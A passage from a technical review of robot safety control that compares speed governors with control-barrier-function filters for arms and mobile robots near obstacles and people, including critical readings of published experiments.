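| None | 0.80 m/s | 0.60 m/s | 1.00 m/s | 0 |
| Cap on total speed | 0.32 m/s | 0.24 m/s | 0.40 m/s | 0.60 m/s |
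| Scaling until the approach speed is low enough | 0.40 m/s | 0.30 m/s | 0.50 m/s | 0.50 m/s |
| CBF-QP | 0.40 m/s | 0.60 m/s | 0.72 m/s | 0.40 m/s |

Both governors keep the direction that the policy chose, while the CBF-QP keeps all of the sideways speed, which turns the motion 19 degrees away from the wall. The directional governor in the third row solves the same problem as the CBF-QP, with the added restriction that its output must be a slower version of the nominal command. If the policy had commanded motion straight at the wall, all three layers would have produced the same result.

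The difference grows if the policy keeps repeating its command. Under either governor, the robot stays on its straight line, moves at most 15 centimetres sideways and slows gradually to a halt at the margin. Under the CBF-QP, it slides along the wall at 0.6 m/s and may get round the end. The filter steers only in a limited sense, because it has no goal or map and passes on whatever sideways motion the policy commands.

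The layers also behave differently once a robot is inside the margin. If $h$ is negative, the CBF condition requires $h$ to rise, so the CBF-QP moves the robot back out. With a clearance of −2 cm and $\gamma = 2$, it commands a retreat of at least 4 cm/s even if the policy commands no motion. A governor leaves the robot where it is until the policy commands a retreat.

### Robots that need room to brake

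The ramp assumes that the robot can change its velocity instantly. A real robot has inertia, and its motors control acceleration, so its approach speed at any given moment is already fixed. If $h$ is just the clearance, the CBF condition therefore contains nothing that the filter can change.

Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, gives the extreme example of a robot touching a wall and moving into it at the speed of light. A function of distance alone classifies this state as safe.

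The remedy is to include the braking distance in $h$. For approach speed $v$, clearance $c$ and maximum deceleration $a$, let

$$h = c - \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

The edge of this safe set, where $h = 0$, is $v = \sqrt{2ac}$. That is the governor's square-root limit without a reaction time. The rate of change is

$$\dot h = -v\left(1 + \frac{\dot v}{a}\right),$$

and full braking, $\dot v = -a$, makes it exactly zero. The robot therefore always has a command that meets the condition, as long as its brakes really deliver $a$.

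The CBF filter intervenes before the robot reaches the edge of the safe set, and $\gamma$ determines how early. With a clearance of 0.2 metres, $\gamma = 2$ and maximum braking of 2.5 m/s², a robot moving at 0.3 m/s may still accelerate at up to 0.5 m/s². At 0.5 m/s it must slow down at 1 m/s² or more, and at 0.8 m/s by at least 2.05 m/s². It needs full braking only at 1 m/s, the edge of the set. A governor that follows the square-root curve would not intervene below 1 m/s, except to allow for reaction time.

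Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, use the square-root limit for teams of robots that brake at different rates. When two robots approach each other, they add the two decelerations because both robots will brake. Near a person, only the robot's own deceleration should count. The limit applies to speed along the line between the two robots, not to sideways motion, and does not apply when the robots are moving apart. They tested it on a Magellan Pro robot and three Khepera III robots.

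The condition can also take the approaching person into account. Parma and colleagues define $h$ using the smallest separation that would occur if the arm made a worst-case stop now, which they calculate from the person's measured speed and acceleration. Including acceleration makes the prediction more accurate for someone who is already slowing down, but like a measured speed, the prediction can be out of date before the arm has stopped.

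If $h$ ignores actuator limits, the filter can require more braking than the actuators can produce. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* shows this with cruise control. A simulated car travelling at 18 m/s, with a target speed of 22 m/s, is 150 metres behind a car travelling at 10 m/s. The barrier requires a gap of at least 1.8 seconds, so $h = D - 1.8v$, where $D$ is the distance between the cars and $v$ is the speed of the car behind. The filter keeps the gap, but the car accelerates and brakes beyond the usual comfort limits because nothing bounds the force on the wheels. The paper then constructs a smaller safe set containing only states from which the car can keep the gap without exceeding the braking limit.

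### Delay, disturbances and time steps

Many robot arms accept velocity commands, and engineers often keep the distance-only $h$ and leave inertia to the tracking controller. *Safety-Critical Kinematic Control of Robotic Systems* (2020) warns that the guarantee then covers the robot's idealised motion but not its full dynamics. The paper adds an energy term to the barrier to extend the guarantee to the full dynamics. Braking distance is a simple version of the same idea, since it equals the robot's kinetic energy divided by the braking force.

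Distance alone can be enough if the tracking controller is fast. *Model-Free Safety-Critical Control for Robotic Systems* (2021) proves this for a controller whose velocity error shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\lambda t}$. The condition is

$$\lambda > \gamma,$$

and the robot must also start with a small enough error for its clearance. An arm whose error shrinks by 63% every 0.1 seconds has $\lambda = 10$, well above the example's $\gamma = 2$. A legged robot that takes 0.6 seconds has $\lambda \approx 1.7$, so its designer would have to lower $\gamma$ and accept slower approaches. The paper suggests increasing $\gamma$ gradually from zero.

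The assumption about the error is strict, because the error has to shrink even while the command is changing. A simple controller that always lags behind a falling command needs $\lambda \ge 4\gamma$ to be sure of stopping before the margin. The brakes also limit $\gamma$, just as they limit the slope of any ramp. With a top speed of 1 m/s and a maximum deceleration of 2.5 m/s², $\gamma$ can't exceed 2.5 per second.

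Engineers often don't know $\lambda$ for a commercial arm. Shen, Kim and Sloth (2025), in *Towards Data-Driven Model-Free Safety-Critical Control*, use a neural network to estimate it from recorded motion, then bound how often the error fails to shrink at that rate. They tested the method on a UR5e arm. The guarantee is probabilistic, and a learned policy may command motions unlike the recorded ones. For a governor, measuring the stopping distance directly is easier than estimating a decay rate.

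*Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that, under disturbances, the filter keeps the robot inside a slightly enlarged safe set. If tracking errors push the robot toward an obstacle at up to 0.05 m/s and $\gamma$ is 2, it may end up 2.5 cm ($0.05/2$ m) inside the margin. A ramp governor has the same problem. A larger $\gamma$ reduces the intrusion but requires harder braking.

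The guarantee also assumes that the filter acts continuously, but a real filter calculates a command and holds it for a time step $\Delta t$. On a straight approach, a robot with either a governor or a CBF filter can use up at most a fraction $\gamma\,\Delta t$ of its clearance in each step, so it can enter the margin if $\gamma\,\Delta t$ exceeds 1. This fraction is 0.2% with $\gamma = 2$ and a thousand checks a second, but 125% with $\gamma = 5$ and a new distance every 0.25 seconds.

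Sliding along the wall causes an extra error that a cap on total speed avoids. Suppose the gripper is at the margin of a round bin, 30 centimetres from the centre, and moves along the wall at 0.6 m/s. The CBF-QP permits this because the motion is parallel to the wall at that moment. If the filter holds the command for 0.1 seconds, the gripper moves 6 centimetres in a straight line and ends up 6 millimetres closer to the curved wall. A cap on total speed would already have stopped the gripper at the margin.

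### When no command meets every condition

Near fixed obstacles, a velocity-controlled robot that is outside every margin can always satisfy the CBF conditions by standing still. If it is inside two margins at once, the conditions may have no solution. Suppose the sorting box is 45 centimetres wide, the gripper's monitored point is midway between two walls, and the safety margin is 25 centimetres. The clearance from each wall, after subtracting the margin, is −2.5 centimetres, so with $\gamma = 2$ the gripper would have to move away from both walls at 5 cm/s or more, which is impossible.

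A governor stops the robot in the same position, so the block doesn't get into the box either. The engineer has to reduce the margin or exempt the walls. But the governor still gives a definite command, zero speed, whereas with the CBF-QP the robot's next step depends on the fallback the programmer chose.

Robots with limited acceleration can run out of permitted commands more easily. One barrier may require strong braking while another requires a sideways push, and the motors may not be able to deliver both at once. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) derives tests that certify a whole region of states in advance. The tests also find the smallest gain (a number that plays the role of $\gamma$) that works there, and they identify conflicts that no gain can remove. The paper's examples are a simple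 mass and an aircraft. The method applies to linear systems with flat boundaries, so it does not cover a jointed arm among curved obstacles.

Some designs avoid conflicts by making one condition soft. The cruise controller, for example, may miss its target speed but must keep the required gap. Softening the safety condition itself would always produce an answer, but that answer would no longer be guaranteed safe.

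### Standstill behind an obstacle

A CBF filter can also stop a robot permanently even when every condition has a solution. If an obstacle lies exactly between the robot and its goal, the nominal command points straight at the obstacle and has no sideways component for the filter to keep.

Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, prove that a CBF-QP creates a new standstill point only where the robot is on the boundary, $h = 0$, and its nominal motion points straight into the obstacle. Which direction counts as "straight" depends on how the filter weights changes to different parts of the command. Choosing a different $h$ for the same safe set, or a different $\gamma$, doesn't remove these points.

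A standstill point matters less if the robot can drift away from it. At a *saddle point*, the robot gets stuck only if it arrives along one particular line, and a small disturbance frees it. At a *stable* point, the robot gets stuck if it starts anywhere in a surrounding region. For robots moving in a plane, Mestres and colleagues show that a filter around a bounded obstacle creates an odd number of isolated standstill points, and that saddle points outnumber the others by one, so there is always at least one saddle point. They also construct a non-convex obstacle for which stable points remain whatever goal-reaching controller the engineer chooses.

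The filtered robot may also circle forever or move away without limit. In a plane, suitable filter settings rule out the circling. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the nominal controller and the filter together, which removed stable standstill points in simulated examples. Both analyses assume a nominal controller that would reach its goal from anywhere if there were no obstacles, and the 2026 method also requires that controller to be linear. A learned policy is not guaranteed to meet these assumptions, though the randomness in a diffusion policy may be enough to push the robot off a saddle point.

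Governors bring the robot to a standstill much more often than a CBF-QP does. Suppose the robot is at zero clearance and the policy commands 0.8 m/s toward a wall and 0.6 m/s along it. A CBF-QP removes the motion toward the wall and keeps the 0.6 m/s along it, while both kinds of governor stop the robot. At zero clearance, a directional governor stops the robot whenever part of the command points into the obstacle, and a total cap stops it whatever the command. The task then continues only if the obstacle moves or, with a directional governor, if the policy commands a new direction.

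### Potential fields as a special case

Artificial potential fields can also leave a robot stuck. Singletary and colleagues prove that they are a special case of CBFs. The proof takes the attraction as the nominal command and turns the repulsive potential $U_{\text{rep}}$ into a barrier:

$$h = \frac{1}{1 + U_{\text{rep}}} - \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is a small positive number. The potential is zero far from the obstacle and grows without limit at the minimum permitted distance. The fraction therefore falls from 1 to 0 as the robot approaches, and $h$ reaches zero slightly before the minimum distance. Near that boundary the potential has a slope, and a velocity-controlled robot can always choose a direction and speed that meet the CBF condition. This makes $h$ a valid CBF. The converse fails, since not every CBF comes from a potential field.

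The two methods act differently even with the same repulsion. A potential field pushes the robot whenever it is within the obstacle's range of influence, even if it is already moving safely past. A CBF filter intervenes only if the nominal command would break the condition. In one of Singletary's examples, a simulated robot had to pass two obstacles. With potential fields, it reached the goal when the range of influence was 1 metre or 0.25 metres, got stuck at 0.5 metres and started to oscillate at 0.1 metres. With a CBF based on distance, it reached the goal without oscillating at every value of $\gamma$ tested.

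That example has only two obstacles and one starting point, so it doesn't contradict the standstill results. The team also flew a quadrotor with both methods, using only onboard sensing, and found that the CBF gave smoother flight and changed the commands less.

Li and Sun (2024), in *A Comparative Study of Artificial Potential Fields and Safety Filters*, derive the potential-field controller from a CBF-QP. They tighten the condition so that the repulsive potential must fall at a rate equal to the square of the repulsive force, whereas an ordinary CBF condition would let it rise for a while. Under a further assumption, the filter's output is then exactly the sum of attraction and repulsion. Potential fields often keep robots farther from obstacles than necessary because they correspond to a filter that requires a retreat where a slower approach would be safe.

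### Wrong dynamics

A CBF filter uses a model of the robot to predict how each command will change $h$, so the prediction is only as accurate as the model. *LBA-CBF* (AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the model is wrong. A simulated quadrotor carried an unknown payload that added 30% to its mass. It had to fly through five narrow gates while the wind reversed direction three times without warning. The nominal controller flew straight at the goal, so all obstacle avoidance came from the filter.

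The paper's own filter keeps a bank of 11,341 possible models, each with a different combination of wind, drag and payload. At each control step, it compares each model's predictions for the last 0.1 seconds with what happened. It then applies the CBF condition using either the best-fitting model or all models that fit almost as well. The table shows the results from 26 starting positions.

| Filter | Avoided collisions | Also reached the goal |
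|---|---|---|
| Given the true dynamics | 100% | 100% |
| LBA-CBF | 100% | 100% |
| Adaptive, with a shrinking safety margin | 88% | 88% |
| Adaptive, with a fast force estimate ($\mathcal{L}_1$) | 69% | 62% |
| Disturbance observer | 62% | 62% |
| Fixed worst-case bounds | 100% | 0% |
| Fixed model without wind or payload | 46% | 0% |

The filter with worst-case bounds avoided every collision only because the quadrotor climbed out of the test area within 0.35 seconds and did not return. The comparison somewhat favours LBA-CBF, since its models included the payload's effect on the controls, while the three adaptive competitors treated every error as an outside force.

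In every collision the team observed with the adaptive competitors, the optimisation had no solution near an obstacle, and the software then passed on the nominal command, which steered the quadrotor toward the goal regardless of obstacles. This fallback is especially dangerous with an unpredictable policy. A robot that can stop safely should brake instead, but a quadrotor in wind needs a good estimate of the forces even to hover.

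When a fan blew a real miniature quadrotor toward an obstacle, the fixed-model filter let it cross the safety boundary in six of eight flights, while LBA-CBF prevented any crossing in all eight. LBA-CBF's guarantee holds only if the bank always contains a model that does not overestimate the real robot's safety, the filter retains that model, and the optimisation has a solution. The guarantee also requires that a change in the dynamics does not itself put the robot in an unsafe state.

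A speed governor requires less information about the robot than a control barrier function does, only a worst-case reaction time and deceleration. Because its limit is based on these worst-case values, the robot moves more slowly than necessary when it is carrying nothing.

### A critical review of hidden assumptions

Kim argues in a review that many published safety guarantees for CBFs are circular, because they rest on the assumption that a safe command always exists, without proof that this holds for the real motors. Kim therefore calls a proposed function, such as the distance to an obstacle, a *candidate* CBF. It becomes valid only once someone has shown that, everywhere in the safe set, some command within the actuator limits meets the CBF condition.

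Many demonstrations can't reveal this gap because they use robots that obey velocity commands instantly. Kim calls such robots passively safe, meaning here that they stay safe if they receive no command. This differs from the guarantee that a robot is at rest in any collision. To show how little these demonstrations prove, Kim compared a CBF-QP with a naive rule that only checks whether the robot would hit something in the next step or two. The test used ten fixed obstacles and 100 random trials per setting.

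| Simulated robot | Filter | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys velocity commands instantly | Naive rule | 0% |
| Obeys velocity commands instantly | CBF-QP | 0% |
| Has inertia | Naive rule | 87–93% |
| Has inertia | CBF-QP, gain of 1 or 2 | 0% |
| Has inertia | CBF-QP, gain of 5 | 50–82% |

The ranges cover top speeds from 1 to 5 m/s, with acceleration limited to 5 m/s². For the robot with inertia, the CBF-QP used a version of the condition with two equal gains. High gains let the robot approach fast and brake late, and its motors then couldn't brake hard enough. Kim points out that a single collision proves a setting invalid, but the runs without collisions don't prove that the low gains are valid.

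The review also includes a crowd simulation. Kim trained two navigation policies by trial and error, one with an ordinary reward and one with an extra reward for meeting the CBF condition. Each policy then drove a velocity-controlled robot among 10 to 20 moving obstacles, with and without a CBF-QP. The results over 500 runs with 20 obstacles were as follows:

| Policy | Collisions without the filter | Collisions with the filter |
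|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 19.4% | 10.8% |
| Extra CBF reward | 15.6% | 9.8% |

The filter reduced collisions more than the training reward did. This fits Kim's distinction between a safety-informed policy and a safe one, since the filter removes dangerous commands that the reward only makes less likely. But about one run in ten still ended in a collision, even though the filter didn't have to account for inertia on this robot. Kim attributes the remaining collisions to safety conditions that the robot can't satisfy all at once within its limits, and to the filter acting only ten times a second when the theory assumes continuous control.

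Much of this criticism also applies to a governor. A ramp too steep for the brakes is only a candidate in Kim's sense, and testing it on a simulated robot that obeys instantly would not reveal the mistake. A long series of clean test runs proves no more for a governor than for a CBF filter. Kim also notes that the CBF theorem requires commands to vary smoothly enough with the robot's state. Stepped zones fail this requirement, as does the square-root limit without a reaction time, because its slope is infinite at zero clearance.

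The criticism that a solution may not exist applies only partly to a governor, because it can always command zero speed. Its guarantee still depends on starting to brake in time.

With moving obstacles, a governor avoids infeasibility by guaranteeing less. Kim describes an obstacle's motion as a "virtual drift" that changes $h$ whatever the robot does. If a hand approaches at speed $v_h$, the CBF condition limits the robot's approach speed to

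$$\gamma h - v_h.$$

With $\gamma = 2$, a clearance of 0.2 metres and a hand approaching at 1.6 m/s, the limit on the arm's speed toward the hand is −1.2 m/s, so the arm has to retreat at 1.2 m/s or more. If it can retreat at only 1 m/s, the CBF-QP has no solution once the clearance falls below 0.3 metres. A governor in the same situation stops the arm, and the hand may still hit it.

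## Slowing or steering when people move nearby

When a hand comes toward the robot, a speed governor slows the arm along its path, while a filter based on a control barrier function (CBF) may push the arm aside or back. Two teams have compared these responses, with seemingly contradictory results. Römer and colleagues found that an arm that slowed on its path finished the sorting task almost twice as often as one steered by a CBF filter. Parma and colleagues found that an arm that only slowed completed 41 laps of a pick-and-place path in the time a CBF-filtered arm completed 994. Part of the disagreement arises because Römer's team used a learned policy, while Parma's used a scripted path.

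### From action chunk to timed path

Römer's team calls its filter path-consistent safety filtering (PACS). Its nominal command is the fastest smooth trajectory through the waypoints of an action chunk. This trajectory assigns a time to every point on the path. On the real arm, each joint could turn at no more than 1.25 to 2 rad/s, with an acceleration of up to 10 rad/s² and a jerk of up to 400 rad/s³. Engineers can make the robot move more gently by lowering these limits, without changing the policy.

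With nobody in the workspace, the new timing alone cut the average time for the sorting task to 21.7 seconds, from 25.2 when the policy's actions went straight to the tracking controller. The success rate was 93% in both cases.

Like SARA shield, PACS checks the next short segment of the timed path every millisecond, along with an attached fail-safe trajectory that would stop the arm. If the check fails, the arm follows the last fail-safe trajectory that passed. It speeds up again as soon as that is safe, and in practice it often brakes briefly without coming to rest.

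*Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (2022) presented an earlier filter of this kind, and Thumm and colleagues cite its finding that the filter interferes less when it runs more often than the policy issues commands. A filter that checked only once per chunk would have to confirm that a fifth of a second of motion and the stop after it were safe. A hand can move so far in that time that the filter would block many harmless motions.

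The arm stays on the policy's path only until the next chunk arrives, about 0.2 seconds later. By then, a slowed arm has covered only part of that path, and the policy plans a new one from the arm's current position.

### Why the policy does not know its speed

Römer and colleagues deliberately gave the policy on the real arm camera images and joint angles but no velocities. In the demonstrations, the arm passes each point of the task at a typical speed. If the policy received velocities, a braked arm would produce inputs unlike those in the demonstrations, even in a familiar position. Without them, an arm stopped halfway to the box produces much the same inputs as one moving towards it.

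Engineers who put a governor behind a policy can copy this choice if they control the policy's training. But it is limited because the person and the blocks keep moving while the arm waits, so the cameras may show a combination of arm position and scene that was not in any demonstration.

The simulated policy, in contrast, received the positions of the gripper and the objects at the last two time steps. The difference between the two gives the speed, so the input showed when the robot had stopped. PACS still worked well in simulation, which suggests that hiding the speed helps less than argued, or that these tasks tolerate errors.

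### Results in simulation and on the real arm

The simulated tasks were lifting a cube, putting a can into a bin and fitting a square nut onto a peg. Römer's team ran them in *Human-Robot Gym* (2023), a simulator for robots that work near people, and added a ball that moved across the tabletop in fixed patterns. The table lists success rates over 100 runs per task in the SSM mode (no contact with the ball while the robot is moving) and the PFL mode (gentle contact allowed).

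| Controller | Lift | Can | Square | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original controller, no filter | 100% | 99% | 74% | 91% |
| PACS with braking switched off | 92% | 83% | 34% | 70% |
| CBF filter | 11% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Path-consistent, one action at a time, SSM | 97% | 26% | 0% | 41% |
| Path-consistent, one action at a time, PFL | 94% | 33% | 4% | 44% |
| PACS, SSM | 97% | 80% | 30% | 69% |
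| PACS, PFL | 93% | 85% | 38% | 72% |

Planning through the whole chunk raised success by 28 percentage points over handling one action at a time. The older method also keeps to the path, but it almost always failed the task that needs the most precision, so slowing down while staying on the path is not enough by itself.

The team tested three tasks on the real arm, with 30 runs each: sorting blocks, taking a block from a moving hand, and putting a fork into the mouth of a printed face. They compared PACS to a version of itself with braking switched off.

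| Task and policy | Success without braking | Success with PACS | Time in violation without braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, diffusion policy | 77% | 80% | 67% |
| Handover, diffusion policy | 100% | 97% | 32% |
| Handover, SmolVLA | 77% | 80% | 41% |
| Feeding, diffusion policy | 63% | 63% | 85% |

With PACS, no run violated a constraint. The team concludes that braking leaves task success almost unchanged, within five points. Across all four rows, 95 of 120 runs succeeded without braking and 96 of 120 with it. These results are consistent with the team's conclusion but can't establish it, because a loss of about nine points could go undetected in samples of this size.

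The CBF filter ran only on the sorting task, since CBFs are better suited to tasks without contact. It succeeded in 43% of the runs, compared with 80% for PACS. Its successful runs also took slightly longer, averaging 35.8 seconds against 32.6. One safety step took 0.64 milliseconds with the CBF and 0.20 with PACS, so both fit into a one-millisecond control cycle.

### The out-of-distribution argument

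Römer and colleagues attribute the gap to the policy's training data. The people who recorded the demonstrations had no safety filter running, so the arm never had to dodge anything. When a CBF filter pushes the gripper sideways, the wrist camera shows the blocks from an angle that the demonstrations may not include. The policy's next command is then less reliable and can move the arm further from the positions in the demonstrations. The team's plots of the gripper's paths show that PACS kept the gripper inside the region the demonstrations covered, while the CBF filter often pushed it out. The policy sometimes failed to recover, and when it did recover, it usually took a few seconds.

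This account is plausible, and the problem is worse with a hand than with a slow object. A CBF that allows for a hand approaching at 1.6 m/s, with a gain of 2 per second, makes the arm retreat once the clearance falls below 80 centimetres. In a shared workspace, the filter would push the arm back for much of the task.

The plots show that displacement and failure occur together, but not that one causes the other. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, came closer to testing causation by keeping the CBF filter and the number of demonstrations the same and changing only what the demonstrations contained. Two vision-language-action models, $\pi_{0.5}$ and GR00T N1.5, each had to put a sponge into a basket and close a drawer with a fixed obstacle in the direct path.

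With ordinary demonstrations, the filtered robot succeeded in 5% of runs using $\pi_{0.5}$ and 40% using GR00T. With demonstrations that took curved or offset routes through empty space, success rose to between 65% and 75%. Demonstrations of how to avoid obstacles raised it to between 75% and 90%. The filter prevented every collision in these runs. Each setting had only 20 runs, so the figures are rough, but a change from 5% to 65% is far too large to be due to chance.

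Huang's team also gives a proof, which supports the idea less than the experiment does. Let $p_0$ be the distribution of states in the ordinary demonstrations, $p_\nu$ that in the varied ones, and $p_S$ that of the filtered robot. A data set with a share $\beta$ of varied demonstrations has the distribution $(1-\beta)p_0 + \beta p_\nu$. By the triangle inequality, its distance from $p_S$ is at most

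$$(1-\beta)\,\mathrm{TV}(p_0, p_S) + \beta\,\mathrm{TV}(p_\nu, p_S),$$

where $\mathrm{TV}$ measures how far apart two distributions are. If the varied demonstrations are closer to the filtered robot's states, adding them therefore helps. But the proof holds $p_S$ fixed, and a retrained policy would lead the robot, and the filter, to different states. It also says nothing about whether closer data produce more successes.

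The experiment confirms that steering worsens the performance of a policy trained only on the direct route, but better training data removes much of the loss. An engineer who can't retrain the policy has to accept the loss.

### Doubts about the baseline

The CBF filter in this comparison comes from *Safety-Critical Manipulation for Collision-Free Food Preparation* (Singletary, Guffey and colleagues, 2022). They designed it to modify a commercial kitchen robot's existing trajectories when objects around the robot changed. A known trajectory gives the arm a path to return to, but the sorting policy has no such trajectory. Römer's team chose, adapted and tuned the filter themselves, and someone with a stake in the CBF filter performing well might have tuned it differently.

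The success rates themselves give some reason for doubt. Lifting a cube is an easy task, yet the filter's response to one moving ball cut the success rate from 92% to 11%. The same kind of filter allowed 43% success on the real arm with a person reaching across the table, so the result evidently depends a lot on the set-up.

In the simulation table, the original controller averaged 91% without a safety filter, but PACS with its braking switched off averaged only 70%. The team attributes most of this 21-point drop to converting gripper positions into joint angles. The two systems also differed in how long they acted on each observation, 0.4 seconds for the original controller and 0.2 for PACS. Switching braking on lowered the average by only about one more point, so slowing accounts for little of the total drop from replacing the original controller with PACS in this simulation. The CBF filter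 used the same conversion, so its 4% should also be compared with 70%, not 91%.

The published improvement of "up to 68%" is the difference in percentage points between PACS in the mode that allows gentle contact (72% success) and a CBF that allowed none (4%). With the same contact rule for both, the gap is 65 points. On the real arm it is 37 points, or 24 successes against 13. That gap is unlikely to be chance, since the 95% ranges for the two success rates are roughly 63–90% and 27–61%.

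A CBF filter can make a learned policy safer with little loss of task success. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026) put one behind $\pi_{0.5}$ in simulation, with five ellipsoids covering the gripper, wrist and forearm. The arm had to do its task without disturbing another object, which moved in most of the tests. With the filter, the share of runs in which the arm disturbed the object fell from 66% to 27%. Task success was 63% without the filter and 61% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

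However, the moving objects travelled at 5 cm/s, 1/32 the speed of a hand moving at 1.6 m/s. With Agarwal and Raghunathan's gain of 10 per second, a barrier that allowed for this speed would make the arm retreat only in the last 5 millimetres, so the filter mostly has to guide the arm past something nearly stationary. If the optimisation has no solution, the software passes on the policy's command, and the paper offers no guarantee for moving hazards. Disturbances in 27% of runs may be tolerable when the object is a cup, but would be unacceptable if it were a person's hand.

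The evidence supports slowing over CBFs only when something fast comes close and the policy has learned a single route. In that case, a filter that keeps the arm on its path preserves far more of the policy's ability.

### Stopping has a price too

RAIL, a filter by Jung, Anthony and colleagues (2024), checks the part of the policy's plan that the robot is about to execute and searches for a safe stopping motion to follow it. If either step fails, the robot carries out the stop it already has in reserve. An optimisation computes the stopping motion, which can stay close to the policy's plan but doesn't have to follow its path. The method assumes that obstacles stand still.

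In a simulated task, an arm had to pick up a can among clutter. Jung's team measured success and, separately, success without any violation.

| Policy | Success | Safe success | Steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 78% | 58% | 723 |
| Diffusion policy with RAIL | 68% | 68% | 1,385 |
| ACT | 74% | 62% | 1,435 |
| ACT with RAIL | 58% | 58% | 1,294 |

ACT is another imitation method that outputs action chunks. Römer and colleagues cite RAIL as an example of a filter that distorts the policy's actions and causes a notable drop in performance. That description is incomplete for the diffusion policy, whose success fell by ten points but whose *safe* success rose by ten, because many of the unfiltered successes involved pushing the clutter aside. The clearer drawback is that the runs took nearly twice as long.

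Policies performed better with the filter when they took new observations more often. Averaged over eight versions of the diffusion policy, RAIL raised safe success by 9.25 points when the robot executed 8 steps between observations and by 2.25 points when it executed 16. For ACT, safe success rose by 2 points with 8 steps and fell by 7.2 with 16. Executing fewer steps at a time probably helps because the policy gets an updated observation sooner when the robot hasn't moved as planned. The sorting policy executes 6 steps between observations.

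The randomness of a diffusion policy can also help a stopped robot resume moving. In one run that Jung's team illustrates, the policy generated one unsafe plan after another until it happened to generate a safe one, which RAIL allowed. If the scene did not change, a deterministic policy would have kept generating the same unsafe plan.

### Speed scaling on a scripted path

Parma's team had no learned policy. A simulated UR10e arm, a six-jointed industrial model, repeated a fixed pick-and-place path for 15,000 seconds, a little over four hours, while the software replayed recorded movements of a person. They compared three controllers:

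- *Speed scaling only* keeps the arm on its path and reduces its rate of progress according to the SSM formula.
- *A free CBF filter* tracks the moving reference as closely as the CBF condition permits and may leave the path.
- *A CBF with speed scaling* can do both. It chooses the joint accelerations and the rate of progress together, with penalties for leaving the path and for falling behind.

| Controller | Laps | Waypoints reached | Mean rate of progress | Time per lap |
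|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed scaling only | 41 | 100% | 0.15 | 366 s |
| Free CBF filter | 994 | 62.91% | – | 15 s |
| CBF with speed scaling | 789 | 92.91% | 0.81 | 19 s |

The times per lap follow from the number of laps. The free filter's 994 laps are less impressive than they sound, because this controller can't slow its reference, which moves on whether or not the arm keeps up. So 994 is probably just the number of times the path fits into 15,000 seconds. The combined controller's 789 laps agree with this, since 81% of 994 is 805.

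With the free filter, the arm missed more than a third of its waypoints. Counting only the waypoints it reached, the free filter's 994 laps equal 625 complete ones, and the combined controller's 789 equal 733. The difference would be larger in a real pick-and-place job, because a missed pick wastes the rest of the lap. Under the free filter, the arm also swung into the person's part of the workspace. The person's motion was recorded and couldn't change in response, but someone working beside the arm might jump back or reach out to fend it off.

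The combined controller is supposed to keep the arm inside a narrow tube around its path. Parma and colleagues list the tube's width as 4.43 radians for the first two joints and more for the others. But 4.43 radians is about 254 degrees, which would hardly restrict the arm, so they may have meant 4.43 degrees. If the printed value is right, the penalties in the optimisation kept the arm near its path and the tube had no effect. Either way, the combined controller's mean error was 1.4 centimetres in simulation, compared with 3.8 for the free filter. On the real arm, the mean errors were 1.1 and 2.3 centimetres.

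### An unequal contest

The 41 laps are a poor measure of what slowing can do, because the speed-scaling controller always assumed that the person was approaching at 1.6 m/s. When someone stood still a metre away, it limited the arm to 0.56 m/s, although the person's true speed would have allowed 1.60 m/s. It stopped the arm completely when anyone was within half a metre, even if they were walking away. The two CBF controllers received the person's measured speed and acceleration, and they were also allowed to leave the path. The experiment doesn't show how much each of these differences contributed. A fourth controller that used the same measurements but stayed on the path would have separated their effects.

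The paper also reports 41 laps, although a mean rate of progress of 0.15 should produce about 150 in the available time, and it doesn't explain the difference. An automatic search tuned the controllers' parameters to maximise progress while limiting errors and safety violations, but the tuning was uneven because no parameter settings could make up for one baseline having to assume the worst about the person.

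The extra laps did not come at the same level of safety, either. Here, $h$ is the smallest distance predicted for a worst-case stop, minus the 25-centimetre minimum. In a test on the real arm with live tracking, the combined controller's $h$ sometimes turned negative. In some of these moments the arm was already retreating, as it should. In others it was still moving toward the person, because the person had sped up faster than predicted and the arm couldn't reverse quickly enough within its acceleration limits.

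The team acknowledges that this is potentially hazardous and suggests a larger minimum distance. That would also reduce the number of laps, so the reported 789 depends on a setting that the team would make more cautious. They don't report how often these moments occurred or how the speed-scaling controller performed on the same measure. Their conclusion that the method "mathematically guarantees safety" holds only while the person behaves as predicted and the arm can deliver the acceleration that the condition requires.

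Computation was less of a problem. The solver missed its two-millisecond deadline in 0.0004% of cycles, or about 30 times in a 15,000-second run, and each time the arm repeated its last command. When the conditions had no solution, the controller braked as hard as it could, which is a much better fallback than passing on the nominal command.

### What the two results have in common

In each study, the proposed method outperformed the rival approach, which served as the baseline. Still, what each arm had to do after an intervention explains most of the contradiction.

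When a filter pushes a scripted arm 10 centimetres aside, the controller calculates the error from the stored path and steers back, with a small loss of accuracy. The sorting policy has no stored path and must work out its next motion from images that may look unlike anything in its training, so the same push can make it fail the whole task. Parma's team measured laps and waypoints, which barely capture this kind of failure. Römer's team measured task completion, which captures it fully but gives little weight to waiting.

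The slowing filters also differed in the information they used. PACS checks the arm's upcoming path against where the person could be in the next moments. With PACS, the sorting task took about 50% longer with a person present (32.6 seconds versus 21.7), though the comparison is rough because the blocks started in fixed places in the test without a person. Parma's speed-scaling controller used only a distance and assumed the worst case for everything else, and it took 24 times as long as the unhindered path.

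A simple speed governor keeps the arm on the policy's path, as PACS does, so it should preserve most of the policy's ability. But it limits speed by distance and worst-case assumptions, as Parma's baseline does, so the arm may sit idle for much of the day. Neither team tested a distance-based governor behind a learned policy. The favourable results for PACS therefore give some confidence about a governor's success rate, but very little about its working speed.

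### A barrier that only changes the speed

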